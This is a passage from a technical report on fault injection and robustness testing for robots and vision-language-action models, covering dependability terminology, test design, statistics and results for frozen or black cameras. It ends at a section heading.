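# Testing robots and embodied AI under failure, interference and user misunderstanding

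## What is being tested, and the terms the tests use

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses the physical world and acts in it through a machine, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a driverless taxi. Developers mostly judge these machines by how often they finish an assigned task when everything works. A smaller body of research covers what the machines do when a part breaks, when somebody deliberately interferes, or when people nearby misunderstand the robot, grow tired or walk into its path. People from several professions do this research, and they sometimes use the same word for different things.

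In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two current control programs on a simulated robot arm that had to put a bowl on a plate. One camera viewed the table and another was mounted on the arm's wrist. At the start of the run, they froze the wrist camera's image, so the programs kept receiving the same picture while the arm moved. For the first second, the arm's commands pointed in almost exactly the same direction as they would have with a working camera. Between two and a half and four seconds in, their direction was almost unrelated to the normal one, because the picture showed a position that the wrist had long left.

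### One action, followed around the loop

The arm's sensors take measurements, and a program called the policy turns them into a command for the next action. For this arm, a command is seven numbers: three to move the gripper, three to turn it and one to open or close it. A controller converts the command into signals for the motors. The motors move the arm, the arm moves the bowl, and the sensors measure the changed scene. Engineers call this closed-loop control because the policy keeps using new measurements to correct the arm's movement.

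Most of the policies in recent tests are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term to RT-2, a 2023 model that wrote robot actions as text tokens. A VLA starts as a model that has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and further training adapts it to output robot actions. In symbols,

A = π(I, ℓ, q)

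where π is the policy, I the camera images, ℓ the instruction and q the robot's measurements of its own state, such as joint angles and gripper opening. These measurements of itself are called proprioception. Some VLAs do without q altogether, and then the cameras are the only source of information about where the arm is.

The output A is usually a chunk, meaning a short run of future actions, because large models produce only a few outputs a second while motors need tens or hundreds of commands. In Suh and colleagues' simulation, the arm took 20 commands a second, and one of the two policies, π0.5, received a new image after every five. Even with no fault, then, the arm acts on an image that is up to a quarter of a second old. If the camera freezes, the image keeps getting older, because I stays at its old value while q, if the policy has it, continues to update.

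Some newer systems plan a task, then write and run code to control the arm. Kadam and Parsa mention two such Google models from autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The loop is the same, but the generated code can also contain mistakes.

Trouble can enter at any point, and it can come from a fault, an attacker or a user who has got something wrong.

| Point in the loop | Fault | Attacker | Mistaken user |
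|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The image freezes, or a joint reading drifts | Puts up an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes a vision system misbehave | Hangs a coat over the camera |
| Instruction and policy | Speech recognition garbles a word | Forges an instruction or tampers with the model | Asks for "the cup" when there are two |
| Controller | A command arrives late or gets lost | Alters commands on the network | Enters the wrong speed limit |
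| Motors | A joint seizes, or the battery runs low | Cuts the power | Gives the arm too heavy a load |
| World | An object slides | Swaps one object for another | Steps into the path, sure that the robot will stop |

Tests can follow the same layout. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 22 disturbances by whether they enter through vision, language, proprioception, action or the environment. It doesn't sort them by who caused them. A late command has the same effect on the arm whether the network was busy or somebody delayed it, but the cause matters a great deal for the design of a test, because engineers can try to estimate how often faults occur, while an attacker picks the worst moment and a user's mistakes depend on what the user believes about the robot.

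### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives definitions that fit robots well. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error.

Suppose the cable to the wrist camera has a cracked wire. The crack is the fault, and it lies dormant as long as the contact holds. When the arm bends far enough, the connection drops and the computer keeps the last picture in memory. That stale picture is the error, and it does no harm while the arm and the scene stay still, because a new picture would look the same. Then the arm moves, the policy computes a command for a position the wrist has left, and the gripper pushes a glass off the table and breaks it,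 which is the failure.

Whether an event counts as a failure or a fault depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. An old picture is a failure to someone who builds cameras, but an external fault for the policy that receives it. Avižienis and colleagues describe a chain in which one component's failure becomes the next one's fault. The chain can extend beyond the machine, as when glass on the floor is an external fault for the robot vacuum that comes by later.

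The same scheme covers attacks, which are malicious external faults, and user mistakes, which are non-malicious ones. Either usually needs a vulnerability, which Avižienis and colleagues define as an internal fault that lets an external fault do harm. For example, a control program has a vulnerability if it never checks the age of its pictures. Their scheme also distinguishes failures that trigger a warning from those that do not. A black image is easy to recognise as a fault, but a frozen one looks normal unless the software compares it with the clock or the arm's movement.

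Robot papers use "fault" and "failure" loosely. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator, FailBench, with a "failure injector" that disables joints, adds noise to sensors and weakens grippers. In the 2004 vocabulary, those are faults in the robot, and the failure is what the arm then does wrong, such as damaging furniture.

### Task success, side effects and LIBERO

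If the robot puts the bowl on the plate but breaks the glass, whether it has failed depends on what one takes its function to be. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a service can match its written specification and still be a failure if the specification left something out.

Researchers measure task success and physical side effects. Task success is the share of trials in which the robot completes the assigned task. Physical side effects are unintended contacts, dropped objects, and excessive force or speed, and they can occur whether or not the robot succeeds. Both measures need exact rules for what counts. Suh and colleagues, for instance, count a drop only if the gripper first held the object firmly, then lost contact, and the object fell more than five centimetres within a tenth of a second.

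Many of these counts come from LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tabletop tasks. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) originally introduced them to study how a robot transfers and forgets knowledge as it learns one task after another. Each task has a written instruction and 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the arm. In three groups of ten tasks, only one thing varies: where the bowl stands, which object to move, or what to do with the same objects. The other hundred tasks mix these variations, and ten long ones among them form a fourth group. Robustness tests often use these four groups of ten.

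LIBERO counts a task as successful and ends the simulation once all of the task's logical conditions, such as On(bowl, plate), hold. These conditions describe where objects end up, but not how the arm moved them there. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks unchanged and added measurements of force, tilt, slipping and displaced objects. Fifteen policies finished more than 90% of their tasks, but 18–28% of their runs broke at least one safety limit.

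That range depends heavily on the limits. Moving a bystander object by more than five millimetres is a violation, and so is a contact above 200 newtons. These limits are stand-ins for use in a simulator with no people, so the 28% figure should not be read as the share of dangerous runs. The rankings are harder to attribute to the choice of limits. GR00T-N1.7, a recent NVIDIA model, succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than the older OpenVLA-7B, yet a smaller share of its runs stayed within the limits (72.0% against 77.4%).

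A deeper weakness of LIBERO is that its test tasks nearly repeat its training tasks, as *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out. When the researchers moved the objects, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell from above 90% to zero. The stronger π0.5 kept a 38% success rate on one group of tasks. A policy still reached out and closed its gripper when the target object was gone, and it made almost the same movement when the instruction was replaced with random letters.

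A policy that replays a memorised movement will look immune to a garbled instruction only because it hardly uses the instruction. Other models do use it, and perform worse when it is disturbed. When Chen and colleagues gave a distracting instruction to OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version of OpenVLA, it kept 0.4% of its normal success, while several other models kept more than 60%. Across all 22 disturbances, the success rates of the seven models in that study fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. LIBERO is reasonable for comparing one policy with and without a fault, because everything else can stay fixed, but it is a poor guide to how often the same policy would fail in somebody's kitchen.

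### Two meanings of fatigue and of intrusion

Fatigue in a person means tiredness. An operator who has watched a reliable robot for six hours may be slow to notice the one time it goes wrong. Engineers also use the word for worn joints and, more loosely, drained batteries. A simulator can model machine fatigue as a fault that grows over time, and Nguyen and colleagues include increasing joint friction and battery degradation among the faults they simulate. Testing human fatigue requires human subjects and hours of their time. "Wear" and "power loss" are clearer terms for machine fatigue, and using them lets "fatigue" refer only to people.

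"Intrusion" has two meanings in this field. In workplace safety, it means that a person has entered the robot's working area, usually with no bad intent, and tests measure things like distance and stopping time. Reaching in to free a stuck box is a typical example of what safety standards call foreseeable misuse, which is use that the maker did not intend but could have expected. In security research, an intruder is an outsider or a corrupt insider who tries to exceed their authority over a system, and tests measure what an unauthorised person can read or change in the software.

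Someone who physically tampers with a robot can be an intruder in both senses. Avižienis and colleagues count physical tampering as an intrusion attempt, and give the example of someone heating a memory chip with a hairdryer until it makes errors that get past the software's security.

### What changes when the output is a movement

A chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only once somebody acts on it, and there is often time to check it first. A robot's wrong answer is already a movement, and a later command can't undo some of its effects, such as spilled hot coffee. Software agents that can delete files or move money are closer to robots in this respect.

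The loop also lets errors build up. A bad command moves the arm somewhere unfamiliar, the next picture comes from there, and the next command may be worse. Fresh observations can also correct mistakes, and which effect is stronger depends on the disturbance. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the models kept 70% of their normal success on average when some commands went missing, but only 48% when commands arrived late. This is possibly because the policy can still correct from the arm's true position after a lost command, while a constant delay makes every correction slightly out of date. The comparison is rough because delays and losses have no common scale of severity.

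Switching a robot off does not always make it safe. When Nguyen and colleagues cut all control to the shoulder joint of a simulated arm, the arm fell onto the table and struck it at several points. Brakes on the joints would have held a real arm in place. A two-legged robot, however, generally needs power to stay upright, and a robotaxi that stops in its lane becomes an obstacle. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish fail-stop systems, whose failures are all halts, from fail-safe systems, whose failures are all minor, in both cases to an acceptable extent. A halt is usually minor for a desktop program but may not be for an arm holding a pan of hot oil.

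### Which evidence answers which question

Fault injection means deliberately causing a chosen fault at a chosen moment. It can show what that fault does to a given robot, but not how often the fault occurs. Automated search looks for the conditions under which a robot performs worst. Statistical methods estimate how common such failures are, provided that testers know how often those conditions arise.

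Physical attack trials show whether an attack that works on a computer still works in real light, at a distance and with a moving camera. Experiments with people show what users believe about a robot and what they do when it fails. Conformity tests show whether a product meets a stated limit, such as a maximum contact force, but do not assess whether the limit is appropriate.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most concerned physical safety, with fewer on cybersecurity, standards, or ethical and social questions.

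Injury reports and breakdown records from deployed machines are this report's only evidence about harm in ordinary use. They include only what somebody noticed and reported, and calculating an incident rate from them also requires knowing how many hours or miles the machines ran.

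## How a fault-injection experiment is built

A dependable computer may run for years between failures, as Benso and Di Carlo point out in *The Art of Fault Injection* (2011), so engineers who want to see its safeguards work have to cause faults themselves. They developed this method on computers that had to keep running with broken parts. In *Fault injection for dependability validation* (1990), Arlat, Aguera and colleagues physically injected faults into prototypes to test their fault-tolerance mechanisms. Researchers later applied fault injection to robots: a surgical robot in 2015, simulated self-driving cars in *AVFI* (2019), and drones at around the same time.

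The procedure has changed little. A tester chooses a fault, injects it, confirms that it reached its target, measures what the machine does, and compares the result with that of another run or system that differs in only one respect.

### Choosing the fault

Benso and Di Carlo describe a fault by its type, its place and the moment it starts. The number of possible experiments is then

M × L × T

where M is the number of fault types, L the number of places and T the number of moments. Twenty types of fault at ten places in a robot arm, each starting at any of 1,260 simulation steps, already make 252,000 experiments, before anyone varies how long the fault lasts or how bad it is. Testers therefore run a sample, and Benso and Di Carlo warn against letting convenience pick it. In computing, the favourite fault was a single flipped bit in memory, partly because it is the easiest to inject. The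 counterpart in robotics is probably the blacked-out camera, which takes a line or two of code, whereas a worn gearbox takes a physical model of wear.

Robot testers inject roughly six families of faults. The first four rows of this table follow the list Nguyen and colleagues made for their simulator.

| Family | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Readings drop out, or the sensor stops responding in part of its range | Noise, drifting bias, wrong scaling |
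| Actuator | A joint locks, goes limp or loses part of its range | Friction rises, a joint loosens, a motor weakens |
| Gripper | It stops working, or sticks open or shut | The grip weakens |
| Power | Total loss | The battery degrades, the voltage sags |
| Communication | Messages go missing, or a program crashes | Delays lengthen |
| Planner output | The plan has missing fields or broken syntax | – |

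These labels describe the usual case, though noise can also begin abruptly, as when a connector works loose. The distinction matters because the tester can time the robot's reaction from the start of a sudden fault, but a gradual fault has no clear starting point. The robot may adapt to a gradual fault or continue well past the point where a person would have stopped, and the result depends on how fast the tester made the fault grow.

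When a fault starts can matter as much as what the fault is. In Suh and colleagues' simulated runs, π0.5 succeeded 21% of the time when the wrist camera was black from the start, and 77% when it went black only after the gripper had closed. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated car that was accelerating on a motorway when another car changed lanes in front of it, cutting its safety margin (the free distance ahead minus the stopping distance) from 20 metres to 2. The researchers raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that instant, and the car crashed.

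Random injection rarely combines a fault and a scene that together cause a hazard. Jha and colleagues ran 5,000 random injections over several weeks without producing a single hazard. A search program that selected the fault and the scene together found 561 faults in under four hours, and 460 of them were hazardous when tested. The comparison somewhat favors the search, because the random runs included single flipped bits while the search set whole variables to extreme values.

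Duration is easier to vary. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked a joint and released it after a set number of steps. They found that the policy recovered less often the longer the joint had been locked. Severity is harder to vary, because a grade such as "moderate" means nothing until the tester defines it as a number of seconds or newtons, or as a probability.

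### Injecting it and confirming that it arrived

Much robot software runs on ROS, the Robot Operating System, in which separate programs called nodes send each other messages. A fault injector can be another node. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) describes one that sits between a sensor and the nodes that use its data, and corrupts, drops or delays the messages. A script can simulate a crash by killing a node.

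*Avis* (2021) describes a lower-level method for drones that overwrites the reading inside the sensor's driver, triggering the drone's own error-handling code. An injector placed after the driver would never trigger that code. Where the fault enters therefore determines which defences the test covers and how far the damage can spread. In an example from *MAVFI* (2021), a fault in a drone's motion planner corrupts the planned trajectory and then the flight command.

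Some injected faults have no effect because they land in code that never runs. Benso and Di Carlo imagine a program with two branches, only one of which runs. If a tester spreads 1,000 faults over the code, about half land in the idle branch, and counting those as survived would make the program look more robust than it is. Benso and Di Carlo label both these faults and the ones the system masks "no-effect". It seems better to separate them when testing a robot, because only a robot that received the fault and coped with it has shown some robustness.

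*Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) describes Messaline, a French hardware injector with a device at each injection point to sense whether the fault had become active and produced an error. Without such a check, the records can be hard to interpret. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports 2,146 injections on RAVEN II, an open-source surgical robot that a surgeon steers from a console. Most of the faults either had no visible effect or made the system hang or crash before the logging software had recorded the effect in full. Because this grouped very different outcomes together, the researchers repeated selected scenarios and collected the results by hand.

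The injector can also cause problems itself. RAVEN II has one millisecond for each round of motor calculations. When Alemzadeh and colleagues paused the control program to change a value, the pause alone made the instruments vibrate, so they compiled the faults into that part of the software beforehand. A control run with the injector installed but no fault set is a simple way to catch this kind of problem.

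### Measuring against a matched baseline

A success rate under a fault is hard to interpret without comparison runs. If an arm with a slippery gripper drops the block in 60% of runs, the policy may be poor, or the gripper may be so slippery that no policy could have done better. Running the same policy without the fault shows how much the fault lowers the success rate. Running a different controller with the same fault shows how much of that drop comes from the controller.

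Either comparison is more precise with matched pairs, in which both runs share the same starting positions and random numbers. Hardware testers used matched pairs decades ago. In FIST, a Swedish system that Hsueh and colleagues describe, two processors sat in a vacuum chamber with radiation aimed at only one, and the other served as the reference for detecting flipped bits.

### Alpha, step by step

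Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, compared two planners under the same faults. A simulated arm had to pick up a red block and put it down in a marked zone. One planner was Llama-3, a language model from 2024, which read the task and the positions of the blocks and wrote a plan in JSON, a text format with named fields. The other was a script that always hovered over the block, grasped it, lifted it, carried it to the zone and let go. Each planner made 75 runs, and each run used the same random seed, block position and fault settings as one of the other planner's runs.

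Joy injected four faults. Sensor lag gave the planner an out-of-date position for the block. Grip slip loosened or removed the arm's hold as it lifted. An unreachable target shifted the commanded positions outward, beyond the arm's reach. Corrupted planner output deleted fields from the plan's text or broke its syntax. A number I, set to 0.33, 0.66 or 1, controlled the severity. For sensor lag, the formula was

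lag in seconds = 0.10 + 1.40 × I

which requests delays of 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds. Each planner had five runs at each severity of each fault, ten runs with no fault, and five with lag and slip together.

| Condition | Scripted planner | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Sensor lag | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Grip slip | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Unreachable target | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
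| Lag and slip together | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Corrupted planner output | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All | 48 of 75 (64%) | 33 of 75 (44%) |

To judge whether 64% against 44% could be luck, Joy used McNemar's test, which is made for matched pairs. It ignores the pairs in which both planners did equally well. Here both succeeded in 33 pairs and both failed in 27, which leaves 15 pairs that differ. If the planners were equally good, each of those 15 would be a coin toss, and about half should favour each side. In fact the script won all of them. With b for the pairs that only the script won and c for the pairs that only Llama-3 won, the test statistic is

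χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (15 − 1)² / 15 ≈ 13.07

The −1 is a correction for small counts. If the two planners were equally good, the value would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and reach 13.07 about 0.03% of the time, so p ≈ 0.0003. Calculating the coin-toss probability directly gives a smaller p-value, 2 × (1/2)¹⁵ ≈ 0.00006.

All 15 of those pairs come from the corrupted-output condition. In the other conditions, each planner succeeded in 33 of 60 runs (55%), and no pair differs.

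### What Alpha's numbers can support

The scripted planner passed its plan to the controller as program objects rather than text, so the corruption could not affect it. Llama-3 passed its plans as text, and a checking program rejected the damaged ones and sent the arm an empty plan. The 15–0 result was therefore built into the design. A fairer experiment would also write the script's plan out as JSON and put both plans through the same corruption and check. The script would then presumably fail just as often.

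The small p-value does not help with this, because it only rules out chance, which was never a plausible explanation for a difference that follows from how the programs are connected. Thirty corrupted pairs would have given a test statistic of (30 − 1)² / 30 ≈ 28 and a far smaller p-value without anyone learning more. Joy discloses the bypass and interprets the result as a finding about the text interface, not about the model's reasoning.

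Joy also concludes that the language model has no reasoning deficit under physical faults, since the other 60 pairs all agree. That goes too far, because the planners had almost no room to disagree:

- With sensor lag, the reported position was always 2.5 centimetres too high, which was within the gripper's tolerance of about 3.5 centimetres.
- With unreachable targets, the shift took every plan out of reach.
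- With grip slip, the shared random seed decided whether the block fell, and neither planner could look again and pick it up.

The two planners did differ in ways that task success doesn't measure. With an unreachable target at medium severity, the block ended up 32 centimetres from the centre of the zone under Llama-3 and 22 centimetres under the script. At low and medium severity, only Llama-3's runs triggered the safety monitor. That result depends on the monitor's settings, though. It treated a contact as violent only above 3,000 newtons, thirty times the limit that Suh and colleagues used for sustained contact. Joy set the threshold that high because ordinary grasps in the simulation produced 2,000 to 2,600 newtons, which suggests that the simulated contact forces are unrealistic.

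The simulation let the blocks settle for half a second before the planner observed them, so there was only half a second of history to replay as lag. Requests for lags of 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds all produced a lag of 0.5 seconds, which means the study tested only one severity of lag. Joy found this because the software logged the delivered lag as well as the requested one, which shows the value of checking that a fault was delivered as intended.

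Other settings are inconsistent. The formula for grip slip, 0.10 + 0.85 × I, where I is severity, gives probabilities of 38%, 66% and 95% for low, medium and high severity. The paper lists 27%, 52.5% and 86.5%, which would fit severities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The stated distances for unreachable targets don't match their formula either. For corrupted output, the formula gives 46%, 73% and 100%, yet all 15 of Llama-3's plans failed the check. If each run drew its own random number, the chance of the fault hitting all ten low- and medium-severity runs was about 0.4%. Either the fault occurred more often than it was set to, or the draws were not independent.

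Five runs per cell is a small sample, and the effective sample is often even smaller. Under the unreachable-target fault, the final placement error was identical in all five runs of a cell. The simulation and both planners were deterministic, so the five runs were close to one run repeated five times.

The study also covers only one task and one old model. Joy reports 99 pilot attempts with OpenAI models, all of which failed before the simulation started, mostly because of network errors or an exhausted quota. A newer model would have done no better on corrupted output, because the output was corrupted after the model had produced it. The model's age would matter more in a test where the planner could detect a failure and try again, but Alpha has no such test.

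### Simulation, software on a real machine, and hardware

Simulation is fast and makes faults easy to repeat exactly. A Llama-3 run in Alpha took about 16 seconds on average, so all 75 runs took about 20 minutes, and nothing broke. Simulation may not be realistic, however, and *RflyMAD* (Le, Jin and colleagues, 2023) measures its realism unusually directly.

One dataset contains 5,629 drone flights, most of them with injected faults. Of these, 2,566 were fully simulated, another 2,566 used a real autopilot computer to fly a simulated drone (a set-up called hardware-in-the-loop), and 497 were real flights. Researchers used the data to train a detector to tell normal hovering from hovering with one weakened motor. When trained on the pure simulation, the detector was right 97% of the time on hardware-in-the-loop flights but 63% of the time on real flights, where guessing would give 50%. Training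 on hardware-in-the-loop data gave no better results on real flights, at 56%, presumably because the sensor readings still came from the simulator.

Adding a tenth of the real training samples raised both figures to about 96%. Simulated data can evidently be useful when combined with some real data, but two simulations that agree may both be wrong about the real machine. Le and colleagues' result concerns fault detection, and a robot's behavior under a fault may carry over to the real machine better or worse than detection does. In Suh and colleagues' real-robot tests, with ten trials per condition, some effects reappeared and others did not.

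Using software to inject faults into a real machine means the test includes real motors, friction and weight. For their real flights, Le and colleagues modified the autopilot's code to alter motor and sensor signals. This method costs more than simulation and can damage the machine. When Alemzadeh and colleagues fed RAVEN II's motors a constant false torque command, both arms jumped and their cables snapped. Each broken cable put the robot out of action for almost an hour, so the team repeated the riskiest injections only a few times, and this one just once.

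Other groups made similar choices. Le and colleagues tested fewer severe faults in flight than in simulation, because of the cost, and tested no propeller faults in flight. Jo and colleagues locked only two of the joints on their real arm, partly to protect it. Such choices bias the real-world evidence towards milder faults, because researchers repeat more dangerous faults less often on real machines. The evidence can also be scarce. *ALFA* (Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer, 2019) includes 47 real flights of a fixed-wing drone with sudden engine and control-surface faults, but only 13 minutes of flying after the faults in total.

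In hardware injection, the tester disturbs the physical parts. In computing, testers have done this with electrical probes on a chip's pins, radiation, or electromagnetic fields. According to Hsueh and colleagues, these methods reach places that software injection can't, and they disturb the running program less. But probes can damage the chip, and radiation tests are hard to repeat because testers can't control exactly when and where a heavy ion will strike. Benso and Di Carlo consider hardware injection very realistic but usually very expensive to set up.

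The methods are not interchangeable. *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques* (Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues, 2003) compared three physical techniques and one software technique on MARS, a fault-tolerant computer system. Hsueh and colleagues, summarising earlier work on the same system, report that radiation, pin probes and electromagnetic interference produced different types of errors. The same probably holds for robots, where hardware injection might mean unplugging a camera, clamping a joint or oiling the gripper's pads. With oiled pads, a block can slip through the fingers over several seconds, and a line of code that deletes the grip doesn't reproduce this gradual slip.

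The same tool may not produce the same fault in simulation and on a real machine. PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, has built-in fault injection, which is off by default. According to its documentation page, *System Failure Injection*, support varies by failure type and between simulators and real vehicles. A tester who moves from one to the other therefore has to check again that the fault is actually injected.

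## What injected faults have shown about AI-controlled robots

Two studies from 2026 tested current vision-language-action models on a large scale by injecting faults, one into the robot's cameras and the other into its joints. Both used LIBERO's simulated tasks and then ran far fewer trials on a real arm. The camera study also measured what the arm hit, pushed and dropped, and two faults with similarly low success rates can differ greatly on those measures. There is much less evidence about flat batteries and long shifts.

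### Black and frozen cameras

Suh and colleagues tested π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7. In each run they disturbed either the scene camera, which views the table, or the wrist camera on the arm, and left the other working. They either turned the disturbed camera's image black or froze it at the moment the fault began. The fault began at the start of the run or shortly after the gripper had closed. They trained each model once with proprioception and once without. Each of the 32 combinations of model, camera, fault, onset and proprioception had 150 runs on the ten LIBERO tasks in which only the bowl's starting place varies.

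These are the results for π0.5 with proprioception and a fault from the start, as percentages of runs:

| | No fault | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 95.3 | 23.3 | 2.7 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| Another object moved more than 2 cm | 2.0 | 14.0 | 39.3 | 5.3 | 42.7 |
| Force above 100 newtons for a quarter of a second | 0.0 | 1.3 | 36.7 | 0.0 | 36.0 |
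| A joint exceeded its speed limit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.3 | 0.0 | 38.0 |

The arm disturbed surrounding objects eight times as often with a frozen wrist image as with a black one, and it spent 19.5% of its time in contact with things other than its target, against 1.4%. Task success alone could make the two faults look about equally bad, because it was too low with either one for the robot to be useful. GR00T's success rates were even closer together, at 8% with a black wrist image and 0% with a frozen one, but a joint exceeded its speed limit in 3.3% of runs with the black image and 82% with the frozen one.

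Run length can explain only a small part of the difference. Failed runs last longer than successful ones, which gives the arm more time to knock things over, but even in the first 105 steps (about five seconds), π0.5 disturbed other objects in 2.0% of runs with a black wrist image and 23.3% with a frozen one.

The force figures are less certain because the simulator recorded only the largest contact force at each step, not which two things were touching. Some of those forces may come from the arm pressing against itself.

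### Why an old image is worse than none

A black image contains no information about where the gripper is, so the policy has to rely on the other camera, its joint readings if it has them, and patterns learned in training. A frozen image shows the gripper in a position it has since left.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the policy used only the frozen image. The same image would always produce the same command, say a small movement Δ towards the bowl. After n commands the gripper would be at

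xₙ = x₀ + nΔ

where x₀ is its starting position. With a working camera, the bowl would grow larger in the image, and the policy would slow the gripper and close it. With a frozen one, the gripper never appears to arrive, so the arm carries on until it hits something or a joint reaches the end of its range. The real policies also had a live scene camera, so their commands did change, but the results fit this picture. GR00T came close to a joint limit in 81.3% of runs with a frozen wrist image and 20.7% with a black one.

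The drift in the commands is also consistent with this. Suh and colleagues measured it as the cosine of the angle between each command and the one in a matched run without a fault, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For π0.5 with proprioception, freezing the wrist image made the cosine fall from about 1 in the first second to −0.10 a few seconds later. With a black wrist image, it was still 0.74 at that point. Some of that gap may arise because the arm in the fault-free run has moved on to the next part of the task while the arm in the faulty run is still heading for the bowl.

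The direction of the arm's movements explains less about how many objects it disturbs when the scene camera fails. Late in the run, the cosine was 0.27 with a black scene image and 0.33 with a frozen one, yet the arm disturbed far more objects with the frozen image. The size of the movements may account for some of this, because an arm that moves less has fewer chances to hit something. Commands were about a quarter smaller than normal with a black scene image, but only 7% smaller with a frozen one.

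A policy that behaves fairly mildly when its close-up camera goes black may not do so in an unfamiliar kitchen, where it can't fall back on a memorised movement.

Both models depended heavily on the wrist camera for grasping. When Suh and colleagues removed the objects from the wrist view only, success fell to 2.7% or less, even though the scene camera still showed everything. In another test, they moved the target by three centimetres in one camera's image but not the other's. When the gripper was within six centimetres of the target, π0.5's command typically followed 87% of the shift if it appeared in the wrist image, and 3% if it appeared in the scene image. A second camera is therefore a poor backup at that stage unless the policy has been trained to use it as one.

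Once the gripper has closed, the scene camera matters more than the wrist camera. When the fault began at that point, π0.5 succeeded in 69.3% of runs with a frozen wrist image but only 6.7% with a frozen scene image. This is probably because the bowl moves with the wrist camera, so a frozen wrist image remains nearly correct. The frozen scene image still shows the bowl where the arm picked it up.

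A frozen wrist image is the greater danger to things around the arm, but a black one can be worse if the fault starts when the robot is already holding an object. Without proprioception, π0.5 dropped the object in 28.7% of runs when the image went black after the gripper had closed, and in 6.7% when it froze. For GR00T, the figures were 42.7% and 6.7%. With proprioception, π0.5's rates were 4% (six runs) and 2% (three runs), a difference that could easily be chance.

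Proprioception helped mostly when images were black. It raised π0.5's success with a black wrist camera from 0% to 21.3%, but didn't improve success with a frozen one, where π0.5 disturbed objects slightly more often with proprioception (42.7%) than without it (37.3%). Joint readings can replace missing information about the arm's position but not about the bowl's, and these policies had no explicit way to detect a mismatch between the image and the joint readings.

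### The same faults on a real arm

Suh and colleagues then trained π0.5 to put a block in a bowl with a WidowX, a small real robot arm. With proprioception, it succeeded in all ten trials with no injected fault, nine of ten when the scene camera's image was black, five of ten when that image was frozen, and none when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. Without proprioception, it failed every trial in which the scene camera's image was black or frozen.

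These results again clearly show the importance of the wrist camera. They are weaker evidence of a difference between black and frozen scene images. If the two faults were equally harmful, a gap at least as large as the one observed (nine successes against five, in ten trials each) would still arise by chance about one time in seven (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.14).

In two of the nine successful trials in which the scene camera's image was black, the arm touched something it shouldn't have. An operator watching for such contacts recorded none in the trials with no fault.

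When the image froze, the simulated arm consistently moved closer to its joint limits, but the real arm did not do so consistently. The real controller may have prevented this by clipping large commands and keeping each joint at least one degree inside its limit. If so, a few lines of ordinary control code removed one of the worst effects seen in simulation. But such code wouldn't stop the arm from pushing a glass off the table, because the glass can be well within the arm's normal range.

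### Repairs that raise success and sometimes contact

Suh and colleagues first tried to repair the problem by blacking out one camera in 20% of the training examples. For π0.5 with proprioception, this raised success from 22% to 94% with a black scene camera and from 2.7% to 53% with a frozen one, although the training included no frozen images. The same treatment for the wrist camera raised success from 20.7% to 73.3% with a black image and from 0% to 30% with a frozen one.

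The benefit hardly extended from one camera to the other. Blacking out one of the two cameras at random during training, still in 20% of examples overall, protected π0.5 fairly well against black images from both, but success with a frozen scene camera was only 12.7%. This training blacked out each camera in only 10% of examples, which explains part of the loss, since blacking out the scene camera alone in 10% of examples gave 34.3% success. For GR00T, no training recipe raised success with a frozen wrist camera above 6%.

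Blacking out cameras during training had mixed side effects. Blacking out the scene camera cut the share of runs with disturbed objects from 25.3% to 6% when that camera froze. For the policy without proprioception, blacking out the wrist camera made joints exceed their speed limits less often when the image froze, but unintended contact rose from 5.9% to 10% of the time, and success stayed at about zero.

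A second repair, which needs no retraining, replaces the model's internal encoding of a camera image with the average encoding of normal images whenever the image is all black or identical to the previous one. With a frozen scene camera, this raised π0.5's success rate from 6% to 68%, and the robot disturbed fewer objects. With a black scene camera, success rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of runs with disturbed objects also rose, from 6.7% to 13.3%.

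Suh and colleagues suggest that a black image suppresses movement, while the average encoding is processed as if it came from a valid image, so the arm moves more freely without having any more information. The effect of replacing the encoding also depends on timing. When the wrist image went black around the moment of the grasp, the replacement reduced success from 77% to 51%.

Some of the extra contact is harmless, because the measure can also count contact with the surface where the object belongs. The displaced objects are harder to dismiss as harmless. Both repairs are designed to help the robot finish the task, and neither makes the arm slow down or stop when a camera fails. A higher success rate is an improvement when no one is near the robot, but a robot next to a person might be safer if it abandoned the task.

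### Locked joints

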